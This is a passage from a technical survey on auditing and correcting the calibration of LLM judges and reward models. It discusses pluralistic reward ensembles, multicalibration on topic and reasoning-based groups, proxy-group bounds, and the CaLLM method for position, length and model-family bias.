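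The most direct remedy is to add the rater's attributes to each case. The auditor can then define groups such as "raters over 60" and would find residuals of +0.3 and −0.3 if age explained the split. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) builds a reward model of this kind, where both the reward and the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the values behind a rater's judgment. The same difference in reward can therefore correspond to a near-certain preference in one group and near-indifference in another. But users of the evaluator must know whose preferences to predict; otherwise they have to average over the groups and get 0.6 again.

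*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids attributes by using a weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of reward functions that score one response above another matches the share of people who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares, and the paper proves that on the order of 1/ε reward functions are enough to keep it at or below ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known preference shares, so the paper's practical method adds reward models one at a time, training each on the remaining error.

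The experiment used four datasets and up to eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B. Two to four models were enough to beat any single reward function, and improvement leveled off at around six. But the single reward function, like each member of the ensemble, had to predict either 0 or 1 for each comparison. One that outputs Bradley-Terry probabilities could in principle output 0.6 directly and have no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts preference shares better than one well-calibrated reward model. The ensemble's advantage is that it contains several coherent points of view, each of which can guide a separate policy. It can also reproduce the cycle of 0.6s, which no single reward function can.

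Halpern and colleagues also prove that extreme reward functions can be removed with a limited loss of calibration, but the theorem is weak where people disagree most. A reward function counts as extreme only if it disagrees with a random rater more than β times as often as the best reward function does, plus a margin, where β is at least 2. In one of the datasets, only 63% of raters on average sided with the majority, so even the best reward function disagrees at least 37% of the time. With β = 3, an extreme reward function would have to disagree more than 100% of the time, so none could qualify.

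A calibrated ensemble also doesn't reveal who holds which view. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of people produce the same preference shares. Two random raters of one pair agree 52% of the time whether the population consists of the 0.9 and 0.3 camps or of identical people at 0.6. Repeated labels from the same person distinguish these populations. If a rater's choices on two such pairs are otherwise independent, the rater prefers the first response both times with probability 0.45 in the divided population and 0.36 in the uniform one. Auditors should therefore record which rater gave each label, even if they collect no attributes. To certify that an evaluator is right for a particular community, they also need to know who belongs to it.

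### Scores with more than two values

Many evaluators grade responses on a scale, and a developer may want to predict more than the average grade. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains reward models to output a probability for each quality grade. After merging the grades into bad, normal and good, it reports an ECE of 5.2% for its best model on RewardBench, compared with 26.7% for the baseline. An auditor can check each probability as before, using a yes-or-no label such as "people consider this response good".

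Some other summaries of the grades, such as the variance among raters, cannot be audited this way. If every rater gives one answer a 2 and another a 4, the variance is zero for each answer, and an evaluator that outputs zero for both is correct. But the auditor pools cases with the same output, and the pooled grades have a variance of 1, so the patching algorithm would replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

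*The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) shows that, under mild conditions, a continuous summary can be multicalibrated if and only if it is elicitable, meaning that some loss function is lowest on average at the summary's true value. The mean is elicitable through the squared loss, and quantiles such as the median have a suitable loss too. When answers with the same value of an elicitable summary are pooled, the pool also has that value. For example, if every answer has a median grade of 4, so does the pool. The variance lacks this property, so it is not elicitable. Even with yes-or-no labels, an answer that everyone accepts and one that everyone rejects each have a variance of 0, but together they have a variance of 0.25. For such labels, the auditor can check the predicted probability p instead, because it determines the variance of each answer, p(1 − p).

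The variance can still be multicalibrated together with the mean. If the auditor pools only cases with the same predicted mean and the same predicted variance, the answers graded 2 and 4 stay in separate pools. Likewise, the average grade among the harshest tenth of raters can't be multicalibrated alone, but it can be multicalibrated together with the grade that marks off that tenth. Noarov and Roth's algorithm alternates between correcting the two predictions. Its guaranteed limit on the number of corrections grows with the fourth power of the number of bands instead of the square.

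Rubrics add a complication because raters score one response on several criteria at once. The algorithm of Farina and Perdomo can predict a joint distribution over such scores. Their example is rainfall in the 50 US states, but the same approach could be used for accuracy, completeness and style. For each criterion, some tests check whether errors in the predicted mean are related to features of the case or to the predicted means. Other tests multiply two scores, so they can detect an evaluator that gets each average right but misses that inaccurate answers also tend to be incomplete.

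The guarantee needs many labels. If the features, the test weights and the vector of scores each have length at most 1, the average error on each test is at most 0.07 after 10,000 cases. With ten criteria scored from 0 to 1, each score has to be divided by √10 to meet this condition. On the original scale, the limit is 0.22 for a mean and 0.69 for a product of two scores, which is too loose to be useful. A million cases would lower these limits to 0.02 and 0.07.

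The tests also use the predicted means only through weighted sums and do not check each confidence band separately. Farina and Perdomo note that a band-by-band guarantee would take vastly more cases. Their algorithm also learns the actual score after every prediction, so the guarantee covers only cases that people have scored, not later responses that nobody scores.

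## Choosing groups of prompts when the input is text

A prompt and its response don't come with columns that define groups, such as age, income and address in a bank's table of loan applicants, so the auditor has to construct the groups. They can use any information about the case. The only requirement, as Detommaso and colleagues point out, is that a program can determine which groups a new case belongs to, because those groups determine which patches to apply.

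Auditors have four main sources of groups:

- topic labels: benchmarks often sort their questions by subject, but prompts from real users rarely come with such labels;
- clusters of embeddings: an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts, and a clustering algorithm finds texts that lie close together;
- yes-or-no questions: a language model answers questions about each case, such as whether the prompt is ambiguous;
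- written reasoning: many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a group can contain, for example, the cases where the model corrected itself.

Clusters are easy to produce, but they have no names and may not match any distinction the auditor cares about. Groups from yes-or-no questions are easy to interpret and extend, but an annotating model has to answer the questions for every new case, and it may answer wrongly. Groups can also come from known judge biases, as in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026). The next section covers this approach, along with a theorem on groups that an algorithm can access only through embeddings.

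### Confidence in answers to questions

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply multicalibration to the confidence of language models. They used four models and six sets of questions. To get an initial confidence score, they asked the model whether an answer was true or false and computed

f(x) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

from the probabilities of the next word. The label Y was 1 if the answer was correct.

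To form clusters, they reduced each text embedding to 20 numbers and fitted a mixture of overlapping clusters to these numbers and the confidence score. For annotations, they gave a language model questions from the datasets and prompted it to design overlapping categories. It produced 23, including "algebra", "common misconceptions" and "hypothetical scenarios".

Detommaso and colleagues found that patching one confidence band of one group at a time overfitted, because many bands held few cases. They therefore patched all of a group's cases on one side of a score threshold, such as all algebra answers with a score of at most 0.7. This can still bring the average residual in each band to zero, because if the average is zero for scores up to 0.7 and for scores up to 0.6, it is also zero for the scores in between. They also tried a logistic regression on the original score and the group memberships,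 which guarantees only multiaccuracy.

On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the average Brier score of the four models was 0.305 before correction. With clusters as groups, threshold patching lowered it to 0.225 and logistic regression to 0.224. Ordinary histogram binning, which ignores groups, lowered it to 0.230. Threshold patching beat histogram binning on five of the six datasets, but never by more than about 0.005. The original patching algorithm did worse than histogram binning on all six. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from ordinary calibration.

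MMLU also has its own topic labels, so Detommaso and colleagues could test the annotations. They repaired the scores on the topics that a language model assigned, then measured the errors on MMLU's true topics. Averaged over 16 topics, threshold patching reduced the squared calibration error from 0.091 to 0.023, while a version of Platt scaling that ignores groups reduced it to 0.027. By this comparison, using groups helped on every topic, but only modestly.

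### Biographies and demographic groups

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, defined groups using data from outside the text. They had two language models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people and split each biography into separate claims. Each claim was a case, with Y = 1 if Wikipedia supported it. They grouped the claims using data about each person from Wikidata, a public database: sex, nationality, involvement in professional sport, presence in a film database, and number of Wikidata entries. Single attributes and pairs of attributes gave 77 groups.

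Ordinary calibration worked well overall but poorly in some groups. For Llama, one confidence score was the share of the model's other biographies of the same person that contained the claim. After Platt scaling, this score had a squared calibration error of 0.0002 over all claims but 0.058 in the worst group, or typical errors of about 0.015 and 0.24. Adding group memberships to the regression lowered the worst group's squared error to 0.006, a typical error of 0.08. The largest improvements were for people with few Wikidata entries, who probably appear less often in the models' training data.

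The study has two important limits for an audit. Language models, not people, decided whether Wikipedia supported each claim. Liu and Wu also dropped groups with less than 5% of the test data, so the results don't cover rarer ones. The benefit depended on the amount of data. In a second experiment with only 683 people, the regression with groups reduced Llama's worst squared error from 0.050 to 0.035.

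### Groups from the model's reasoning

Groups based only on the question can't separate good answers from bad answers to similar questions. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) add groups based on how the model reasoned. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answer questions from four benchmarks: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The model then rated each answer as true or false without seeing the reasoning, which gave the initial confidence score. The correctness labels came from the benchmarks' answer keys.

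For topics, Fedorova and colleagues clustered the embeddings of the questions, which gave between 27 and 42 overlapping groups per benchmark. The clusters matched MMLU's subjects fairly well. For example, one contained 62 of 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of 31 college ones. For reasoning, a larger model, Gemma4-31B, read each chain of thought and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. They included whether the reasoning:

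- expresses uncertainty about the answer or a fact needed for it;
- treats at least two answers as plausible and gives reasons for each;
- retracts or revises an earlier claim;
- checks a key step by a second method;
- leaves a contradiction unresolved.

Gemma did not receive the original question, the separate final answer, the correct answer or the confidence score.

One example comes from MMLU questions on computer security. After multicalibration on topics alone, these were the test responses with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8:

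| Chain of thought | Responses | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several plausible answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| All others | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Together | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The confidence looks right across the topic as a whole, but it is 26 points too high when the model hesitated between answers and 14 points too low otherwise. The 26-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors, but Fedorova and colleagues chose this example from 39 topics and ten questions, so chance may have inflated the gaps.

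The results on whole benchmarks are stronger evidence. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions:

| Groups used for repair | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial score) | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
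| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

Adding the reasoning groups did not systematically worsen calibration on topics. The average error across topics hardly changed. The worst topic's error rose on some benchmarks and fell on others, but these changes were within the margin of error.

Repair on reasoning groups also improved calibration on topics, even though the algorithm never used the topics. In all six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues display, answers with an initial confidence above 0.9 were less accurate than predicted if the reasoning expressed uncertainty and more accurate than predicted if it didn't. One correction can therefore help in many topics. They say this pattern suggests that the errors depend on how the model reasoned rather than on the question. That conclusion is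 too strong for PopQA, where the worst topic had a squared error of 0.192 after repair on reasoning groups, compared with 0.090 after repair on topics.

Some of the gain may come from Gemma's greater ability. With Qwen3-8B itself as the annotator, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by about 5 to 9%, and with the smaller Qwen3-4B by 2 to 5%. A stronger annotator may describe the reasoning more accurately, but it may also detect that an answer is wrong, which could affect its replies. The experiments don't compare the method with Gemma's own verdict on each answer, which would help distinguish these explanations.

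Fedorova and colleagues also tried simpler groups, defined by the length of the reasoning and by how often it contained phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". On the first three benchmarks, these groups lowered the Brier score by 7 to 9%, about as much as the groups based on Qwen3-8B's annotations. On PopQA, they lowered it by only 1%. An auditor can compute these simpler groups without running another model.

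These methods need a written chain of thought. Typed decision models and reward models that output only a number don't write one, so an auditor would have to use the reasoning of the policy that wrote the response, if it is available.

### When an extra group improves accuracy

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for including a group. A group is externally important if users need the scores to be right on it, as with medical questions. An extra group is internally important if it gives the algorithm information about the errors beyond what the required groups provide. For example, nobody needs a guarantee for answers whose reasoning contains a self-correction, but grouping those answers may still reveal errors.

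The formal definition compares the extra groups with a run of the patching algorithm on the required groups. At each step, the algorithm picks the most valuable patch, which in the basic version is the one that lowers the Brier score most. The extra groups are internally important if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. At some step, a patch on an extra group would have been more valuable than the one the algorithm picked.
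2. When the algorithm stops, the evaluator is still not multicalibrated on the extra groups.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the final Brier score only if they are internally important. If neither condition holds, the algorithm picks the same patches with the extra groups as without them and stops at the same point, so the final evaluator is identical. (The proof assumes that required groups win any ties.)

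Internal importance is not sufficient, because a patch that is best now can prevent better ones later. In their counterexample, three kinds of answer, A, B and C, are equally common. The only required group contains A and B, and the extra group contains all answers:

| | A | B | C | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | |
| Initial output | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Repaired on A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
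| Repaired with the extra group too | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

With the required group alone, the algorithm corrects A and B separately because their outputs differ. Each patch lowers the Brier score by 0.21. With the extra group, it can patch A and C together, since both have an output of 0.2. Their average share of correct answers is 0.8, and moving both outputs to 0.8 lowers the Brier score by 0.24, so the algorithm chooses this patch. But B's output is already 0.8, so A and B now have the same output. They also belong to the same groups, so no later patch can separate them, however strict the tolerance. An auditor should therefore check on held-out labels whether adding groups helped. On all four benchmarks, the algorithm picked a reasoning patch over a topic patch at some step, and the first such patch lowered the held-out Brier score more than the topic patch would have.

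### Unsafe responses and new benchmarks

An appendix applies the method to Qwen3-8B as a judge of whether responses from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, were unsafe. Y recorded whether people had labeled each response unsafe. The reasoning groups came from questions about the judge's own chain of thought. Repair on topics lowered the Brier score from 0.166 to 0.107, and adding the ten original reasoning questions lowered it only to 0.106. Adding five more questions written for safety lowered it to 0.102. One of these asked whether the reasoning describes a concrete way that the response could cause harm.

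General questions about uncertainty and self-correction thus contributed little to this task. The extra questions may also have increased the error on the worst topic, where squared error was 0.068 with topics alone and 0.106 with all fifteen questions, though the uncertainty is large. Fedorova and colleagues removed responses with inconsistent safety labels, so the test leaves out many of the cases where people disagree.

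Another appendix reports tests of each repaired predictor on the other three benchmarks. In all twelve combinations, using topics and reasoning together gave a lower Brier score than using topics alone, and in eleven of them, reasoning alone gave the lowest score of the three. This makes sense because a new question may not fit any of the old topics, while a reasoning feature such as "expresses uncertainty" means the same thing on every benchmark.

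Even the groups that transferred better sometimes transferred poorly. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of the PopQA questions. After repair on MMLU, the Brier score on PopQA was 0.468 with topics, 0.259 with topics and reasoning, and 0.245 with reasoning alone, compared with 0.109 after repair on PopQA itself. Repair on PopQA with both kinds of groups worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 without repair to 0.269.

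### Errors in the group labels

When a language model decides which answers belong to a group, it sometimes gets them wrong. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, bound the damage. Let e be the share of all cases that the annotator puts on the wrong side of the group's boundary, and let B be the evaluator's Brier score. Then

joint error on the true group ≤ joint error on the annotated group + min(e, √(B·e)).

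The two joint errors differ only through the mislabeled cases. No residual is larger than 1, so these cases can add at most e. The second term gives a tighter limit when B is smaller than e. The same bound holds for multicalibration.

Like other joint bounds, this one is weak for rare groups. With e = 0.02, annotation errors can hide any average residual on a group with 2% of the cases. Gemma found an unresolved contradiction in only 402 of 14,609 chains of thought, so an annotator that always answered "no" would agree with Gemma on 97% of cases without finding any of the 402.

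The annotator's errors do the most harm when they coincide with the evaluator's. Suppose a group should contain 1,000 answers that cite invented sources, and the sources in half of them are convincing. The judge overrates those 500 answers by 0.4 and is right about the others on average, so its average residual on the group is −0.2. If the annotator also fails to recognize the convincing sources as invented, it puts only the other 500 answers in the group, and the auditor finds an average residual of zero.

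*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can bias an analysis even when accuracy and agreement between raters are high, for example when a model consistently misclassifies certain topics or does worse on some linguistic styles. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) says that different language models are likely to have different systematic errors, so the choice of annotator is never neutral. An auditor can reduce the risk of shared errors by using an annotator from a different model family than the judge, and can estimate e by having people check a sample of the group labels.

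The auditor can also define the group by the annotator's reply, as in "answers for which Gemma outputs yes". Then there are no labeling errors, and the guarantee holds for that group even if Gemma's reply is wrong about the text. This is enough to improve the scores, so Fedorova and colleagues need only consistent labels, and the chain of thought doesn't have to reflect the model's actual computation. But someone who wants a guarantee for answers with invented sources still needs to know how accurately Gemma identifies them. Replacing Gemma with a newer version would also change the group.

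### Groups chosen after seeing the labels

Auditors often get ideas for groups by reading the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose an auditor reads the 50 cases with the largest residuals, notices that many of the answers contain dates, and adds the group "contains a date". The evaluator will probably look wrong on this group when tested on the same labels, even if it is right about answers with dates in general, because the auditor picked the group for its errors.

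The simplest remedy is to use separate data for each step. Fedorova and colleagues built their clusters on one sample, fitted the patches on another and measured the errors on a third. They also used the first sample to choose cutoffs for reasoning length and the frequency of phrases like "perhaps", because they used the correctness labels to make those choices.

If there are too few labels to split, the auditor can use a bound that holds for a whole collection of groups at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* obtains such bounds with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the labeled cases to estimate how much results vary by chance. The collection can be infinite. Because the bound covers every group in the collection, the auditor can look at the data before choosing one. But a group that the auditor thinks of only after reading the errors may not belong to the collection,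 in which case testing it requires new labels.

### Kinds of prompts that nobody listed

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for errors without a list of groups. Their method estimates the average residual near each case from similar labeled cases, giving more weight to closer ones. It also learns what counts as similar, using a small neural network that rearranges the cases so that these local averages are as far from zero as possible. This brings cases that the evaluator overrates close to each other and moves them away from those it underrates.

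Without a restriction, the network could put every case in its own neighborhood. Each local average would then be the residual of a single case, which is mostly noise. The method therefore penalizes neighborhoods that contain too few cases, and it chooses its settings by checking whether the corrections lower the Brier score on held-out data.

In a simulation with 10,000 cases, the predictor was overconfident in one cluster, underconfident in another and well calibrated in a third. Although it looked almost perfectly calibrated overall, the estimates of its local calibration errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. In tests of twelve language models on four benchmarks, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar often found regions of over- and underconfidence, though some models had similar errors everywhere. When the errors varied a lot between regions, correcting them locally worked better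 in the worst regions than isotonic regression or temperature scaling.

The method isn't guaranteed to find every such region. The regions it finds also have no names, so to turn one into a group, the auditor has to read some of its cases, work out what they have in common, and write a rule. The auditor then has to measure the group's average residual on new labels, because the algorithm used the original labels to find the region. The search covers only the kinds of prompts in the labeled data, so if none of them are in Swahili, it can't reveal that the judge overrates answers in Swahili.

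## Correcting position, length and model-family bias in LLM judges

A judge with length bias gives the longer of two answers too high a probability of winning. This bias is a nonzero average residual on a group of comparisons, so the repair methods described above apply to it. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* treats position, length and model-family bias this way, and defines a judge as biased on a group if the group's average residual is far from zero in at least one confidence band.

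For length, the groups are comparisons where the first answer is shorter than the second, equally long, or longer. For family bias, a judge's preference for answers from its own model family, the groups depend on which of the two answers comes from that family. For position, the paper first labels the two answers A and B by a fixed rule, such as the alphabetical order of the models that wrote them. Comparisons that show A first form one group, and those that show B first form the other. The labels are needed because every comparison has a first and a second answer, so position alone doesn't divide the comparisons into groups.

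### How CaLLM corrects a judge

The method, CaLLM, has three steps:

1. The judge reads each comparison once and states a probability that people prefer the first answer.
2. A language model turns each answer into an embedding. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other, which removes much of what the answers have in common, and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. MCGrad, the boosting algorithm from Meta, receives these numbers, the judge's probability and the human labels, and learns a correction.

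In its basic form, CaLLM doesn't tell MCGrad which comparisons belong to which group. The trees have to find the judge's errors from the compressed embeddings, which may not show, for example, which answer is longer. The paper's main theorem bounds the bias that can remain on a group in this situation. For one confidence band, the bound is

|average residual on the group| ≤ (t + λφ + ψχ) / s,

where s is the group's share of the cases in the band. The other terms are:

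- t, the error that the algorithm tolerates on the rule that stands in for the group;
- λ, how much the judge's true error varies among cases with the same representation;
- φ, how much group membership varies among such cases;
- ψ, how far that rule is from the part of group membership that the representation does show;
- χ, a limit on the judge's error that is still visible in the representation.

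The products mean that a group is protected if the representation captures either the group or the judge's error. Suppose 100 comparisons have the same representation, half of them are in Swahili, and the judge is right on average over all 100. If its error is the same on every comparison, it is also right on the Swahili half, even though the algorithm can't identify that half. If the representation did include the language, the algorithm could correct each half separately. A bias remains only if the language and the error both vary among comparisons with the same representation, and vary together. The covariance measures this joint variation and is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, here λ and φ.

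The paper proves that this product can't be dropped from the bound in general. For example, suppose a judge outputs 0.5 on every comparison and the representation is the same for all of them. People prefer the first answer 60% of the time in half of the comparisons and 40% of the time in the other half. Then λ is 0.1, φ is 0.5 and s is 0.5, while the other terms are zero. The bound is 0.1, which equals the judge's error on each half. For a hidden group with 1% of the cases, the same λ gives a bound of about 1, which is uninformative.

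An auditor can't compute this bound from one label per comparison, because λ depends on the true probabilities. The bound helps explain when a correction is likely to work, but an auditor can't use it to certify a particular judge.

### Certificates for groups that nobody recorded

Bharti and colleagues have a cruder bound that an auditor can compute. As explained earlier, it adds a term to the joint error on a proxy group, and that term depends only on the proxy's error rate and the evaluator's Brier score. They tested it on two census tasks and a set of chest X-rays, using proxies for race or sex that they had trained on other features. They then multicalibrated a decision tree on the proxy groups. The table shows the joint calibration error that the bound could certify for the true groups:

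| Task | Missing attribute | Certified error before repair | After repair | Highest listed proxy error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.122 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.079 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.092 |

After repair, most of the certified error seems to come from the proxies. Patching the predictor further can't remove that part, so the auditor would need better proxies. Two other X-ray models started with certified errors of 0.11 and 0.12, which repair hardly changed.

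The two bounds can differ widely for an LLM judge. In the CaLLM experiments, trees trained on the representation identified the family groups with a median accuracy of 98% and the position groups with 76%. Under the cruder bound, a proxy for family adds at most 0.02 to the joint error, while a proxy for position adds up to 0.22 if the judge's Brier score is 0.2. Each position group holds about half of the cases, so the average error within a group could exceed 0.4. CaLLM's bound for position can still be small if the judge's hidden error is small.

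### Naming a group, and when accuracy must rise

If the auditor adds group membership to the representation, φ and ψ become zero, leaving only the tolerated error t divided by the group's share of the band. This removes the error due to the embeddings, but a correction for a small group is still hard to estimate from few labels.

A second theorem concerns accuracy. The corrected judge can be more or less accurate than the original only where it reverses a verdict, meaning that the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of 0.5. The theorem requires the corrected judge to be multicalibrated on two groups: comparisons where the original judge chose the first answer, and those where it chose the second. Then

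gain in accuracy ≥ E[|2f(x) − 1| · 1{verdict reversed}] − 2α(τ₁ + τ₂),

where f is the corrected judge, α is the multicalibration tolerance, and τ₁ and τ₂ measure the noise in the two groups.

Suppose the correction reverses 10% of verdicts, with a confidence of 0.6 in each new verdict. If the corrected judge is exactly calibrated on these cases, 60% of the new verdicts are right and 40% are wrong, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. This gain is the first term, 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. With two equally large groups, τ₁ and τ₂ are each at most 0.35, so accuracy must rise if α is below 0.014. With a larger α, accuracy may still rise, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

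### Results on five datasets

The main experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, both as the judge and to compute the embeddings. The five datasets differ in size and in the source of their labels:

- PKU: 73,900 comparisons on safety-related prompts, labeled by which answer is more helpful;
- Chatbot Arena: 53,800 votes by users on answers to their own prompts;
- PPE: 10,200 similar votes;
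- RewardBench: 3,000 pairs with manually verified labels;
- MT-Bench: 709 comparisons that human experts judged.

The experiments used five-fold cross-validation. In each of the five rounds, CaLLM learned its correction on four-fifths of the data and was tested on the rest. All comparisons with the same prompt stayed in the same fold.

To measure error on a group, the paper sorts the group's cases by the judge's output, keeps a running total of the residuals, and takes the range of this total. A long run of overestimates or underestimates makes the range large, at whatever scores it occurs. The paper reports the worst group's error for each bias, both as a percentage and in units of the noise expected from a perfectly calibrated judge. For a given judge and dataset, the two figures are proportional, but their ratio depends on how confident the judge is, so the correction changes it. Because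 noise is larger in small groups, the same percentage allows an error about ten times as large on a group with 1% of the cases as on one with nearly all of them.

CaLLM reduced the error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and log loss fell by about 24%. The reductions were much larger on large datasets. For position, the error fell by 77% on PKU and on Chatbot Arena, but by only 15% on MT-Bench and 6% on RewardBench. On RewardBench, the position error rose slightly when measured in noise units.

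Family bias couldn't be measured on PKU, which left 14 combinations of dataset and bias. CaLLM had a lower error than four existing bias-specific methods in 11 of these combinations. The exceptions were position bias on RewardBench and family bias on RewardBench and MT-Bench.

The paper found no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of the 14 cases after correction. Length on PKU and on Chatbot Arena failed this test with remaining errors of only about 5%, because small errors are easier to detect in large datasets. On MT-Bench, errors of 12 to 13% passed. The threshold was also lenient, at 4.71 noise units. The uncorrected judge already passed in five of the 14 cases, including all three on MT-Bench, so the correction changed the result in seven.

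Naming the groups lowered the error in all 14 cases, and all 14 then passed. It helped most with length, where the error fell from 5.6% to 2.8% on PKU and from 7.5% to 4.0% on PPE. It helped only slightly with model family, probably because the embeddings already identify the family almost perfectly.

Other tests gave similar results. With Qwen 2.5-7B as the judge, CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 cases. CaLLM can also use embeddings from a separate small model, which would let it work with judges available only through an API. With those embeddings, it still beat the existing methods in 10 of 14 cases, although its length errors rose on every dataset. Across 1,000 groups generated from embeddings of the prompts and answers, CaLLM reduced the worst of the errors by a median of 52%, compared with 25% for the best existing method.

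### Methods that use the same labels

The four existing methods are weak competitors because none of them fits its correction to human labels. One, for example, asks the judge about both orders and averages the results. An appendix makes a fairer comparison with methods trained on the same labels as CaLLM. One is Platt scaling, which fits two constants and ignores groups. Two others are multicalibration methods, a logistic regression and an iterative binning method, with groups from clusters of text embeddings. The medians for these three methods below follow from the appendix's results:

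| Bias | Best existing method without labels | Platt scaling | Logistic regression on clusters | Binning on clusters | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 36% | 57% | 65% | 62% | 64% |
| Length | 22% | 21% | 21% | 25% | 60% |
| Family | 31% | 37% | 36% | 38% | 46% |

CaLLM has a clear lead only on length. For position, a correction with two constants achieves most of the reduction, which suggests that much of the measured position bias was general miscalibration. The uncorrected judge's errors also suggest this. They were the same for position, family and the 1,000 generated groups (16.11% on Chatbot Arena and 15.01% on PPE), which would be unlikely if the biases were separate.

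This also offers a simpler explanation for a result that the paper presents as support for its theorem. On PKU, the trees could identify the position groups no better than chance, yet CaLLM reduced the position error from 12.3% to 2.8%. The paper attributes this to the hidden part of the judge's error being small. But both answers in a PKU pair come from the same model, so model names can't determine their order. If the order is arbitrary, the position groups are random halves of the data, and any method that corrects the judge's overall calibration will correct them too. The logistic regression reduced the error to 2.9%, almost the same as CaLLM.

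### Whether the corrected judge is a new reward model

The methods trained on the same labels as CaLLM raised accuracy by about 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.6 for CaLLM. The two multicalibration methods among them also use embeddings, but only to sort comparisons into clusters. CaLLM gives its trees the difference between the two answers' embeddings, which may contain information about which answer is better. So the trees may also be predicting which answer is better, in addition to correcting the judge's biases. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

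Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, built reward models from the same components, training boosted trees or small neural networks on embeddings and preference labels. Training took seconds on an ordinary processor. The labels came from a larger reward model, not people. On harmlessness prompts, the small models matched reward models built from whole language models, but on helpfulness prompts they did worse than the better of these. CaLLM's trees have less information about the text, at most 32 numbers compared with 2,048, but they also start from the judge's probability.

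Training the same trees without the judge's probability would directly test how much the judge contributes to CaLLM's accuracy. If those trees were nearly as accurate as CaLLM, most of its accuracy would come from the new model and not from the judge. The paper doesn't report such a test.

A new reward model is more useful if it is more accurate, but the trees may learn patterns that hold only in the dataset. The folds keep prompts apart, but answers from the same models appear in both training and test data. Since the representation reveals the model family, the trees could learn that people usually prefer answers from a certain model. This would raise accuracy on the test folds, but the pattern might not hold for a new model's answers. Such a preference can't explain the gain on PKU, where accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, because both answers in each pair come from one model. An auditor could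 check for this effect in other datasets by holding out all answers from one model.

Preference datasets contain other shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for simple features that predict which answer is labeled as better. In the Safety category, an apologetic refusal predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. In the Focus category, nine of the ten strongest features were properties such as length and formatting rather than words. CaLLM's largest gain in accuracy, from 86% to 93%, was on the original RewardBench, whose preferred and rejected answers often come from different sources. Testing CaLLM on a new set of votes on ordinary answers would show how much of this gain carries over.

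Models can also exaggerate the patterns they learn. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied four reward models and their training data. In that data, when only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers also had a language model rewrite answers to differ mainly in one feature, such as length, structure or jargon. On these pairs, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. An auditor could run the same test on a judge before and after CaLLM's correction. If the correction made the judge more sensitive to lists than people are, average residuals on ordinary answer pairs might not reveal it. According to the CaLLM paper, the method doesn't identify whether a feature causes the judge's errors.

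### Limiting how far scores can move

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a different guarantee, which limits how much a judge's scores can change when someone alters an answer in a way that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting it. This guarantee needs no human labels.

The auditor fixes a batch of cases and a procedure that makes random alterations to one case at a time. Let D be the original batch, D′ an altered one, and M(D) the list of scores that the method reports. The guarantee is

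Pr[‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ] ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖ is the length of the vector of changes. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, an alteration moves the scores by more than 0.5 at most 1% of the time.

The method first measures Δ, the root-mean-square change in the judge's raw scores over many alterations. It then shrinks all scores toward a central value by a factor a, and adds random Gaussian noise to each. The guarantee requires

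a · Δ · √(2/δ) < τ.

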